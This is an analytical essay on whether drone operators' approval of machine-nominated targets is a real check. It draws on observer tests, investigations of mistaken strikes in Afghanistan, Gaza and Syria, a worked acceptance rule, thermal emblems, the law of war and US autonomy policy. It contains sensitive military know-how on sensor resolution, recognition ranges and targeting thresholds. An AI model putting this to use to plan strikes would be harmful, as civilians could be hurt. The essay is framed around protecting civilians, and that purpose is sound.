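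Leaving out the "cannot tell" answers would also be misleading. The observers are right about 115 of the 130 trucks they classify, or 88%, but they answer "cannot tell" for more than a third of all the trucks. An observer who classified only one truck, correctly, would score 100%. For each version of the video, the results should therefore state how many targets the observers confirmed, how many civilian objects they confirmed and how often they could not tell. These counts show whether a link turns correct answers into "cannot tell", which makes the unit miss opportunities, or into wrong confirmations, which can kill people.

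### How well models predict field results

Valeton and Bijl used their results to check TARGAC, a US Army program that uses the Johnson criteria to predict recognition ranges. The pictures came from a 1990 NATO trial at Mourmelon, France, in which tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks drove towards a thermal camera from 4 kilometres to 1 kilometre away.

On average, observers recognised the vehicles from 1.8 times as far away as TARGAC predicted. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, because observers had to choose one of six vehicles each time. Three of the six were armoured personnel carriers, so when one of these was shown, a blind guess would give the right class half the time.

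Observers could recognise individual targets at 0.9 to 3.6 times the predicted range. Multiplying every prediction by 1.8 would correct the average, but the actual range for an individual target could still be anywhere from half to twice the corrected prediction. A newer model that counts cycles in two dimensions reduced the average error to a factor of about 1.3, but the spread stayed the same.

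The ground behind the vehicle was a major cause of the spread. Observers usually recognised one vehicle at 3,900 metres but rarely at 2,600 or 1,900, where it blended into its surroundings. Results for two routes 60 to 200 metres apart were sometimes similar and sometimes very different. Camouflage made no difference for two vehicles, but cut the distance at which observers could recognise a third from about 3,500 metres to 2,000. The weather does not explain the spread, because the air was so clear that it had almost no effect on the predictions.

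Observers often recognised a vehicle more easily when they had watched it for a while than when it appeared suddenly, because they could use what they had seen at earlier positions. Test clips should therefore start when the operator would first see the target. If the operator sees a nomination only seconds before having to confirm or reject it, a long clip would make the task look easier than it is.

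Later tests had better results. In *TOD Predicts Target Acquisition Performance for Staring and Scanning Thermal Imagers*, Bijl, Valeton and de Jong (2000) compared laboratory measurements of six thermal imagers with the distances at which observers answered correctly 75% of the time when viewing pictures from a 1998 NATO trial in Italy. They concluded that the triangle test predicts performance. In *Target acquisition performance*, another TNO study, observers identified hand-held objects at roughly the distances that two models predicted.

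But the models were less accurate for moving cameras and image processing. Signal processing helped observers less than the models predicted, and camera movement did not help them at all, although earlier studies had suggested it would. Movement probably failed to help because it smeared the image. The camera moved faster than in those studies, and the models did not include smear. A drone's camera often moves quickly too, so testers should film from a drone in flight, at the speed and height at which operators will have to confirm targets.

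## Comparing the prediction with strikes on the wrong people

Tests measure how often people misread a picture, while investigations of real strikes can show whether a misreading led to an attack on the wrong people or something else went wrong. Investigations rarely include enough technical data to calculate an image limit, but considering what a perfect picture would have shown and what the actual video shows on careful study helps to separate the causes. If even a perfect picture would not have revealed the mistake, the operators needed other information. If someone who studies the same video can see the truth in it, the operators missed it or disregarded it. If a better picture would have revealed the mistake but the actual video did not, the picture was the limit.

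In answering the second question, reviewers tend to overstate how clear the video was, because they can replay it and already know what happened.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises Major General Timothy McHale's official inquiry. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, but the commander of a US special forces team in the area believed they were insurgents trying to outflank the team.

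A Predator drone had been following the convoy. Its crew sat in Nevada, while analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The crew then told the team by radio what they thought the video showed. The crew, the screeners and other American observers tracked the convoy for more than four hours, according to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011).

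*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) explains that, to justify a strike, operators looked for weapons, men of fighting age rather than women and children, and hostile movements. The video was much better evidence for some of these than for others.

Rifles were probably too small for the camera to show from the drone's altitude of 14,000 feet (4.3 kilometres). In *Kill Chain*, Cockburn quotes the sensor operator as saying he had only ever seen rifles when people moved them, fired them or slung them over their shoulders. *Drone, Inc*, a report by the campaign group CorpWatch, gives the standard Predator picture as 512 by 480 pixels. Adomeit's provisional standard requires one pixel for every 3.4 centimetres to tell a weapon from a tool, so the picture could cover an area at most 17.5 metres wide. Cockburn writes that the crew could usually keep only two of the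 three vehicles in view, and lost detail if they zoomed out even slightly. They could therefore hardly look for rifles and watch the whole convoy at the same time.

The video link made this harder. CorpWatch puts early Predator links at 1 to 3 megabits per second. To fit that link, an encoder would have to compress video with 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second by a factor of 20 to 59. The crew and the screeners still reported several weapons, and the helicopter crews heard that observers had positively identified at least three. After the strike, the team's captain searched the site for a weapon and found none.

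No one watching the video reported women before the strike. According to Reid (2010), a US spokesman said that the crew could see only the people in the back of the pickup and should have reported this ambiguity. In Cockburn's account, the women got out with the men at a riverbank but looked the same as everyone else in infrared. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a cue that thermal images do not show. On either account, the video did not justify the drone crew's radio message to the team that the convoy contained 21 men and no women, and the crew should have said that they could not tell.

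CorpWatch rates the first Predators' camera at level 5 on the video version of the NIIRS scale, and says level 8 is needed to tell a man from a woman or child. If halving the pixel spacing on the ground raises the rating by one level, as it does for still pictures, reaching level 8 would have required one-eighth the spacing. But the rating can't be a strict limit, because the screeners did pick out children.

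The screeners reported first one child, then two. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay based on the inquiry's interviews, recounts that the sensor operator rejected the message with an expletive and the pilot passed it on as "two possible children". The screeners later changed their count to one adolescent. A military lawyer in Kandahar, who also saw the video, called the picture "fairly poor" and concluded that anyone recognisable as a child in it must be quite young. He advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike, and his headquarters arranged for other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The commander on the ground did not know about this and ordered the attack.

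The convoy's direction was visible too. The vehicles had turned away from the team, and the screeners wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, but the crew answered that it was too soon to tell. The screeners then wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be outflanking anyone, and the crew replied only that jets flying over earlier had spooked them. The crew never passed the screeners' assessment to the team. The vehicles were 12.8 kilometres away when the lawyer asked for the distance. A colonel at another headquarters, who was pressing for a strike, thought they were still approaching. He later admitted he had missed the symbol on the video that showed their direction.

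McHale blamed the crew for inaccurate reports and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. None of the failings in the official summary concerns the camera. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two.

When the video was unclear, the crew saw what they expected to see. They took dawn prayers as a sign of the Taliban, and when passengers got out without visible rifles, they assumed the rifles had been left in the vehicles. Holder argues that nobody knowingly misdescribed civilians, but that people who had already decided on a strike read the evidence in whatever way would keep the strike lawful. Having many viewers did little to prevent mistakes because they all watched the same video, and where it showed only a blob, their agreement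 added almost no evidence of what the blob was.

### Sangin, April 2011

On 6 April 2011, a missile from a Predator drone killed a US Marine and a US Navy medic near Sangin in southern Afghanistan. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan" describes the findings of Colonel Randy Newman's 381-page official report.

The drone crew were looking for insurgents who had ambushed a Marine patrol on a road. They found three figures lying in a poppy field, which appeared as fuzzy blobs on the pilot's small black-and-white screen. The figures were members of the patrol firing back at the insurgents. The pilot first warned that they might be animals, but when white flashes of gunfire appeared beside them, he concluded that they were insurgents firing at the patrol.

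The video did not show which side the people in it were on. An analyst in Indiana typed that they were friendly, withdrew this almost at once, and then wrote that he was "unable to discern" who they were. The dead Marine's father later watched the video and, according to CorpWatch, told the newspaper that he could not even tell that the blobs were human.

The video did show which way the three men were shooting. The analyst reported that they were firing west, away from the road. A coordinator and a trainee in California thought the shots were going east and did not relay the analyst's message to the drone crew. When the pilot watched the replay, he saw that the analyst had been right and could not explain why he had earlier seen the opposite. Knowing the direction of fire would have removed the main reason for thinking the men were attacking Americans, though it would not have proved that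 they were Americans themselves.

Accurate radio reports could have settled the question without any video. The patrol's lieutenant reported that all his men were within 50 yards of the road, but some were more than 200 yards away. Newman put much of the blame on the lieutenant and criticised two sergeants for inaccurate reports, but found nobody culpably negligent. He also thought the analysts should have pressed their doubts harder. They replied that they had been trained not to intervene when US troops were in danger unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. Khan (2011) reports in *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* that the Air Force had begun to install equipment that let analysts talk directly to pilots, but that the Indiana base did not have it.

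### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it in one page.

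A strike team in Qatar had followed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he drove around the city. The surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). The team believed the car contained Islamic State fighters and explosives, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). They therefore had to judge whether the driver was running errands for an attack or for aid work, and whether his cargo was a bomb. A sharper camera would not have shown why he made each stop.

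Said told reporters that he had found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that he concluded the interpretation of the intelligence was flawed. He also found that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike (The Truth International).

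The team also failed to notice that there were children at the house. Investigators later saw on the recording that a child was in the compound two minutes before the launch. No one had seen the child at the time, according to CBS News. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child. The evidence was in the video, but a careful person watching it once, at normal speed, might still have missed it. A fair test would give the recording to observers who don't know about the child and ask them who is in the compound.

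### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza and killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen. The main public account of the evidence is DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response*, which Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin wrote for the Australian government. Binskin had no investigative powers, but he questioned the head of the Israeli military's inquiry and watched the full 90 minutes of drone video, without sound.

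The video clearly showed a man on top of an aid truck firing into the air. He was a local guard supplied by a contractor, and the charity had not told the Israeli military about armed guards. A brigade officer thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At a warehouse, the drone operators saw two to four gunmen among 15 to 20 people standing around the charity's cars, and the brigade classified the gunmen as Hamas.

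The operators were right that the men had guns, but video could not show whom the gunmen worked for. The head of the inquiry confirmed that the brigade had identified them as Hamas from the video alone. Binskin could not rule out that the contractor had links to Hamas.

As the aid workers got into their cars, an operator thought he saw a driver put a gun into one of the cars. The inquiry concluded that he was mistaken, as the military had acknowledged the next morning after studying the video. The actual gunmen left in a different car. A second drone followed them to another warehouse, but the brigade decided there was too little time to attack before they went inside.

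Other information could have prevented the error. The charity had given an Israeli liaison office details of its route and vehicles, and photographs of its staff, but these never reached the brigade or the drone operators. The office had no direct line to the aid workers and exchanged messages with them through the charity's headquarters in the United States, apparently until after the cars had come under attack.

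The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the Israeli inquiry found that the operators could not see it at night. Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers*, an analysis published before the inquiry reported, established from photographs of the wrecks that at least one car had a clear logo on its roof. It argued that the logo was probably visible from above, depending on the camera, because drones used for such precise strikes carry cameras with very high magnification.

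High magnification would make the logo large enough to read, but the camera would also have to distinguish the paint from the roof. A daylight camera may have had too little light at 11 p.m., and a thermal camera may have shown no difference between paint and roof. Binskin, unlike Bellingcat, had seen the video that the operators used. He found it sharper than the edited clip that Israel had shown to foreign officials, who called the clip grainy. But he did not dispute the finding about the logos, and he recommended markings that work by day and night. The claim is therefore probably true of the video on the operators' screens. It would be easier to check if Israel published the video and named the camera, or filmed a marked car from the same distance at night.

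It is less certain that a visible logo would have stopped the attack. Officers at the brigade already knew that the cars were accompanying an aid convoy, because higher command had refused permission to strike them beside it. They also believed that Hamas hijacked aid vehicles, so they could have assumed that a car with a logo had been hijacked.

The first strike killed one person, according to Binskin's assessment. Survivors moved to the second car and then to the third. The brigade struck both without identifying the occupants again, which broke the military's own rules. Binskin attributes the other six deaths to that violation. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three.

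### Barisha, October 2019

People picked out the target in all four strikes, but software did so in an earlier American strike in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, describes the strike, which took place near the village of Barisha during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was on his compound. Computer vision software from Project Maven, a Pentagon program, detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

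The three men in the vehicle were on their way home from work at an olive press. Helicopter fire killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

The software had detected the vehicle, which is the lowest of the engineers' three levels, and a detected vehicle may belong to anyone. Without the software, the commander might never have considered attacking it. The review might explain what he saw before he decided, but until the Pentagon releases it, we can't tell from this case whether the picture was good enough for him to correct the nomination.

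### Strikes that a sharper picture would not have prevented

*Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, August 2026) reports an attack in eastern Ukraine in which the pilot of an FPV drone had 15 seconds to look at his target. Russian military channels celebrated the video as a strike on enemy forces until independent monitors realised that it showed a young civilian. If the monitors could tell this from the video, the picture was good enough to identify the target as a civilian, and the pilot either misjudged what he saw or did not care.

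A correct identification can also come too late to protect someone else. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes an American crew in Afghanistan that had tracked a man on a motorcycle for six hours. Their missile would take about five seconds to reach him. In that time, a second motorcycle carrying two adults and a toddler arrived at the same intersection. The missile hit the intersection, and the man they had tracked drove away.

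Sometimes the people at risk are out of view. CorpWatch recounts a case in which the CIA used a drone's heat sensor to check whether anyone else was hiding in a compound. Neither the sensor nor the video revealed two more men who lived there. Walls and roofs block body heat, so people may be inside a building even when a thermal image shows none.

### How often the picture was the limit

The table sorts the main mistakes in the Uruzgan, Sangin, Kabul and World Central Kitchen strikes by the two questions about the video.

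| Strike | What the operators or commanders believed | Why the video did not correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | The passengers had rifles | Picture too poor |
| Uruzgan | There were no women | Picture too poor |
| Uruzgan | There were no young children | Screeners saw them, but others doubted it |
| Uruzgan | The convoy was outflanking the team | Screeners saw that it was not, but the crew did not pass this on |
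| Sangin | The three figures were insurgents | Picture too poor |
| Sangin | They were firing towards the road | The analyst saw that they were not, but nobody told the pilot |
| Kabul | The car contained fighters and explosives | No picture could show what was inside |
| Kabul | There were no children at the house | A child was visible, but nobody noticed |
| World Central Kitchen | The armed guards were Hamas | No picture could show whom they worked for |
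| World Central Kitchen | A driver put a gun into a car | Visible on review, but the operator misread it |
| World Central Kitchen | The cars belonged to Hamas | Picture probably too poor to show the logos |

Four of the eleven mistakes were due to the limits of the video, and every strike except the one in Kabul involved at least one of these four. In five of the eleven, the video contained evidence that people missed, doubted or failed to pass on. Dividing the mistakes differently could give a different total.

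The picture alone does not explain any of the four strikes. It comes closest to doing so in Sangin, where a clear view of the men's uniforms would almost certainly have saved them. But even there, the poor picture did not force anyone to fire. The Indiana analyst saw the same blobs as the pilot and correctly concluded that he could not tell who they were.

Four strikes are too few to estimate how often the picture alone causes a strike on the wrong people. Even if it were the sole cause of 53% of such strikes, about one in twenty random samples of four would include none caused by the picture alone.

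The sample isn't random, either. Journalists and investigators study the mistakes that come to light, usually because survivors, relatives or a well-known organisation contradict the first account. If a blurred picture leads to the death of a farmer whom nobody identifies, the attackers may count the strike as a success. There is also no matching set of correct strikes for comparison. Crews may have hit the right people many times using pictures as poor as those from Sangin, in which case poor pictures would be common in mistaken strikes without causing them.

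The inquiries may also understate the role of the camera, because their task is largely to find out who broke a rule. Said described the Kabul failures as an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He also warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a very unusual strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme.

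Engineers would need the distance, the lens, the bit rate and the recorded video to estimate the image limit for a real strike. Militaries hold much of this material, but the public accounts of these strikes do not include a test in which observers watched the video without knowing the outcome.

All four strikes also involved large drones whose crews could consult other people. Even in Sangin, the fastest case, eight minutes passed between the first report of gunfire from the field and permission to fire. An FPV pilot who can identify a vehicle only two seconds before impact has no time to consult anyone. Video quality may therefore be the limiting factor more often in FPV attacks than in these four strikes.

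## Deciding whether the operator's confirmation counts

An evaluator can settle before a mission when an approval counts as a check on the machine. Operators add something only if they approve right nominations more often than wrong ones. Suppose they approve a share *a* of the military trucks that the software nominates and a share *b* of the civilian ones. Then

odds after approval = odds before approval × a / b,

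where the odds are the number of military trucks for each civilian one. If the software nominates nine military trucks for every civilian one, and operators approve 70% of the military trucks and 30% of the civilian ones, the odds rise from 9 to 21. If *a* equals *b*, the approved trucks include the same proportion of civilian ones as the nominated trucks did, however carefully the operators looked.

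### An acceptance rule

1. State the required accuracy. This means the largest acceptable share of civilian objects among the approved targets, and the smallest share of right targets that operators must approve for the system to be worth using.
2. Find the distances, weather and bit rates at which operators reach that accuracy with the picture on their own screen. Calculate first, then test.
3. Record those limits. Within them, an approval counts as a visual check. Outside them, the commander treats it as if nobody had looked at the picture, and needs other evidence that would justify the attack on its own.

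The rule discounts only an operator's approval of an attack. An operator who notices a child beside the truck should still be able to stop the attack, whatever the distance or the video's bit rate.

### From camera to verdict

Suppose a drone carries the Army's example camera and sends video that has lost as much detail as one pixel of blur would remove. Its software nominates trucks on a road by day, and nine in ten of them are military, so the odds that a nominated truck is military are 9 to 1. The commander accepts at most one civilian truck in every 100 approved, which raises the required odds to 99 to 1. The ratio *a* / *b* must therefore be at least 99 / 9, or 11. The commander also wants operators to approve at least 66% of the military trucks. If they approve exactly 66%, they may approve at most 6% of the civilian ones.

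Pictures with an image limit below 80% are already ruled out. The difference between *a* and *b* can't be larger than D, so D must be at least 0.6, which corresponds to an image limit of 80%.

The TTP model then gives a distance to start from. In a choice between two answers, the 10% of mistakes that the Army's observers made for other reasons reduce *a* − *b* to 0.8 times the success rate in the model, so the model has to predict 75% success. Nobody has published a V50 for telling army trucks from civilian ones. The evaluator borrows the 23.3 for the twelve tracked vehicles, at which 75% success takes about 41 cycles. For a truck with a size of 3 metres and a contrast of 10%, and with a sky-to-ground ratio of 1, the distances are:

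| Air and link | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| 90% of contrast left per kilometre, no compression | 1.4 km |
| 90% left per kilometre, compressed | 0.9 km |
| 40% left per kilometre, compressed | 0.7 km |

The borrowed V50 could easily be wrong, so the unit's own operators now judge received video from the clearer air. They may answer "cannot tell", which counts as not approving. In these invented results, they make 400 independent judgements of each kind of truck at each distance. The last column combines the unfavourable ends of the two 95% intervals.

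| Distance | Military trucks approved | Civilian trucks approved | Civilian share of approved trucks | Unfavourable estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 km | 73% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 km | 66% | 7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1.2 km | 50% | 12% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The system passes at 600 metres and fails at the other two distances. Operators' approvals of trucks therefore count by day, at up to 600 metres, in air at least as clear as during the test, at the tested bit rate or higher, and from the tested angles. If the drone normally locks on at 1.2 kilometres, its operators' approvals do not count, and the unit has to confirm later or get a better picture.

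An approval at 1.2 kilometres still cuts the civilian share from 10% to 2.6%. A commander who has the test results could give it that much weight alongside other evidence. In untested conditions, the size of the reduction is unknown and may be zero. The rule is strict because of this uncertainty and because people tend to treat a human approval as a full check regardless of what the human could see.

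The size of the test also matters. If the same percentages came from only 100 judgements of each kind, the unfavourable estimate at 600 metres would be 1.5%, and the system would fail for lack of evidence. The civilian trucks in the test should be ones the software has nominated. A truck that the software mistakes for a military one is probably harder for a person to identify too, so a test with randomly chosen civilian trucks would overstate the operators' accuracy.

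Whether a system passes also depends on the mix of military and civilian traffic. If only half the nominations were military, the same operators at 600 metres would approve about one civilian truck for every 24 military ones, or 4%, and the system would fail. Certifying a system for a road near the front therefore doesn't show that it would pass in a town.

### What a better picture costs

Flying closer is the surest remedy because it adds detail and leaves less haze between the camera and the truck. At 20 metres per second, going from 1.2 kilometres to 600 metres takes 30 seconds. In that time the truck may leave, people on the ground may hear the drone or shoot at it, and the drone may drop below the radio horizon.

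A longer lens adds detail without the drone having to fly closer, but it does not reduce the haze. At 1.2 kilometres, doubling the focal length narrows the view from about 51 metres to 26, so the operator may lose sight of people near the target. Camera shake also moves the picture twice as many pixels. If the lens opening stays the same size, each pixel receives a quarter of the light. A system with such a lens could block confirmation until the operator has viewed the target through it.

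A second picture, taken from another angle or with another sensor, helps to the extent that operators misjudge it for different reasons than the first. At 1.2 kilometres, operators approved 50% of the military trucks and 12% of the civilian ones. If two operators judged separate pictures, made independent mistakes and both had to approve, they would pass 25% of the military trucks and 1.4% of the civilian ones. The ratio of military to civilian approval rates would rise from about 4 to 17, enough to meet the commander's requirement on civilian trucks, but the unit would let three-quarters of the military trucks go. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A bakery truck with a canvas cover will mislead both operators, whichever side they see it from. A daylight camera and a thermal imager are a more promising pair than two cameras of the same type, since one can record paint and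 the other a warm engine.

Sending a still of the nominated object at full quality undoes the damage from compression. A colour crop of 200 by 200 pixels contains 960,000 bits, which a link of 1 megabit per second carries in about a second if the video pauses. The whole frame would take more than seven seconds. In the calculation above, sending the crop extends the distance from 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres. A second's pause matters little for a parked truck, but it may not be worthwhile for a person on foot, because people are much harder to identify in stills than in video. The better design sends the still and then lets the operator return to the video.

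Operators can learn more by watching for longer, which requires only time. Software can average 16 frames of a motionless scene, about half a second of video, to cut random noise to a quarter of its original level, but this doesn't reduce blur. A turning vehicle shows more of its sides, and a man who spends ten minutes digging is probably holding a shovel. But longer observation also gives people time to become attached to a mistaken idea. Zamarai Ahmadi was mistakenly killed in Kabul after eight hours of observation.

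Super-resolution does not belong on this list, because it adds no evidence about the truck.

### Markings that show up in infrared

People at risk can sometimes change what the operator sees. A painted red cross is usually invisible in a thermal image. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to solve this between 1993 and 1995 with adhesive tape that reflects heat. The tape works best when it faces the sky, because a clear sky looks very cold to a thermal imager. The tape reflects the sky, so it looks colder than the surface around it, which gives off its own heat.

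The first trials, with Switzerland's defence procurement agency, were satisfactory, but a test at sea in March 1995 went badly. The ICRC put crosses of 1.3 square metres on a British lifeboat, and a helicopter with an infrared camera flew over it by day and by night. In continuous rain and under thick cloud, the crew had difficulty making out the crosses, and the picture improved only slightly when the cloud lifted in the evening. In November 1995, a Swiss army aircraft flew over four flags on a roof, ranging from 2 by 2 metres to 10 by 10 metres. The crosses showed up by day and by night, but how clearly they did so depended heavily on their size, and a film of dew made them fainter during the night.

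Loye concluded that thermal tape had become essential for medical buildings and vehicles because armed forces were using infrared cameras. The tests are encouraging for large roofs but much less so for vans. The tested object most like an ambulance was a lifeboat, and its crosses were slightly larger than the one-metre cross in the sample task statement. Loye gives no distances or recognition rates, so a unit would have to film a taped ambulance with its own camera, including on a wet night.

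Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows the emblem to be made of materials that technical means of detection can recognise. The rule is in article 5 of Annex I, whose text appears in Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament. Under the same article, the emblem should be visible from as far away as possible, particularly from the air, and its red parts should go on top of black primer to help infrared instruments. The primer probably helps most with cameras that record reflected infrared light, since red paint can let that light through to the black underneath, but a thermal imager would need the tape.

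Aid convoys cannot always use markings that an operator would recognise, and visible markings can attract looters. Chatham House explains that only medical personnel, facilities and transports with official authorisation may display the emblem. World Central Kitchen's food convoy therefore could not have used it. The charity could have put its own logo in thermal tape, but an operator would have needed to know what the logo meant. According to DFAT, the trucks that carried the charity's aid had no visible markings because the charity wanted to reduce looting.

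Fighters could put the same tape on an ammunition truck, so a cross on the screen is strong evidence but not proof. At night, a missing cross is hardly evidence that a vehicle isn't an ambulance, because most ambulances have no tape. The task statement should therefore forbid operators from concluding that a van has no red cross because none appears in the thermal picture.

A signal could identify a vehicle without relying on the camera. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or Protective Emblems, Signs and Signals*, articles 6 to 9 of the annex already provide for lights, radio and electronic signals. *A next generation protective emblem* goes further by examining markings that work across several frequencies, for a time when weapons may choose targets without human involvement. A radio signal would reach the operator through fog and whatever the video's resolution,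 if the drone has a receiver and the vehicle's crew are willing to risk broadcasting their position.

### Verification and doubt in the law of war

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. On ratifying the treaty, the United Kingdom took "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. Russia and Ukraine are bound by the treaty, but the United States and Israel have not joined it. According to DFAT, however, Mark Binskin found that the Israeli military's view of precautions in attack was similar to Australia's.

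The article contains no accuracy figure, so the 1% in the worked example is a commander's choice. It doesn't require a picture either, and an artillery unit can lawfully attack using other information if that information is good enough. But the duty covers planners as well as operators. An operator may have no way to improve the picture, while the officer who set the lock-on distance at 1.2 kilometres could have set it at 600 metres. If a still takes one second to send and the truck is parked, it would be hard to argue that asking for one was not feasible.

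Two other articles apply when doubt remains after verification. Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether the enemy is using a house, school or other normally civilian object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

These rules apply more clearly to some rows of the task statement than to others. If an operator can't tell whether a person is holding a shovel or a rifle, the doubt is about the person, and article 50(1) applies directly. An ambulance normally serves civilian purposes, so article 52(3) covers doubts about its use. It is less clear that article 52(3) covers a plain truck, because both armies and civilian businesses use trucks, but article 50(1) still applies to the driver.

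Neither article states how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom declared that article 50(1) applies only when substantial doubt remains. Lawyers can therefore disagree about a nomination that is right nine times in ten, but they would have less to disagree about if the operator truthfully answered "cannot tell".

Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Nobody can do this after a drone has locked on and lost its link, so the check before lock-on has to make up for the lack of a later one.

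### American rules and the changes of 2026

The United States changed its position on doubt in July 2023, when the Pentagon updated its Law of War Manual. The earlier version denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, as Lawfare explains, and the update reversed this. Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, by a former combat soldier and military lawyer, objects that the manual gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. Its second part disagrees with Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser who had written that the presumption already reflected American practice.

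Positive identification is a requirement of the rules of engagement, which commanders issue for a theatre or mission and can make stricter or looser. According to the website PolicyRisk, the shooter must have positive identification that the target is a lawful military objective before firing. American forces have commonly expressed the standard as "reasonable certainty", without giving a numerical probability. Because the standard covers all the evidence, a crew with excellent intelligence may meet it despite a poor picture, and even a perfect picture may be insufficient if it shows only an unmarked truck.

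The U.S. Department of Defense has a separate policy for weapons that act partly on their own, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a version from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive requires commanders and operators to use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

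Under the directive, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington institute CSIS, describes this as a test of the human's role in targeting. A drone that attacks only what its operator has confirmed falls outside the definition, even if the operator could see only a blob. The directive also requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

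The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September, so an evaluator should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argues that people routinely confuse the existing categories and proposes tightening the definitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from tools that only recommend targets.

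In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack, according to the Arms Control Association. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

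The phrase "adequate monitoring data" is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing the quality of the operator's picture. An acceptance test would define the phrase precisely. Data would be adequate if operators using only those data could tell the targets from the confusers at the required rate. Records of target selection would be more useful to inquiries if they also included the video as the operator received it.

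### Whether human control is only nominal

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, partly because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval may also not be enough when the picture is poor, even if the operator has plenty of time.

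The critics are right about any system in which *a* and *b* are nearly equal. The software then effectively selects the targets, although on paper the operator does. It is also unfair to make operators answer for mistakes that nobody could have seen on their screens. But the same operator may still have real control over whether and when to attack, and may be able to wait until a road is empty or call the drone back. The criticism also applies only to particular distances and bit rates, so it doesn't count against a system that passes its test at 600 metres and is used at that distance.

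As defenders of current practice point out, the law requires only what is feasible, so an operator who did everything possible with a bad feed may have broken no rule. That does not mean the operator checked anything. Feasibility determines how hard people must try, and *a* / *b* measures what their effort achieved. An operator who has tried everything and still cannot tell is in doubt, so the rules on doubt apply. The defenders' argument is also weaker when a longer lens or a later confirmation was available and somebody decided against it.

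Other intelligence can often fill the gap if it concerns the particular truck on the screen. If three independent sources each favour "military" by a ratio of 4, together they favour it by 64, far more than a mediocre picture adds. But the sources may not be independent. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

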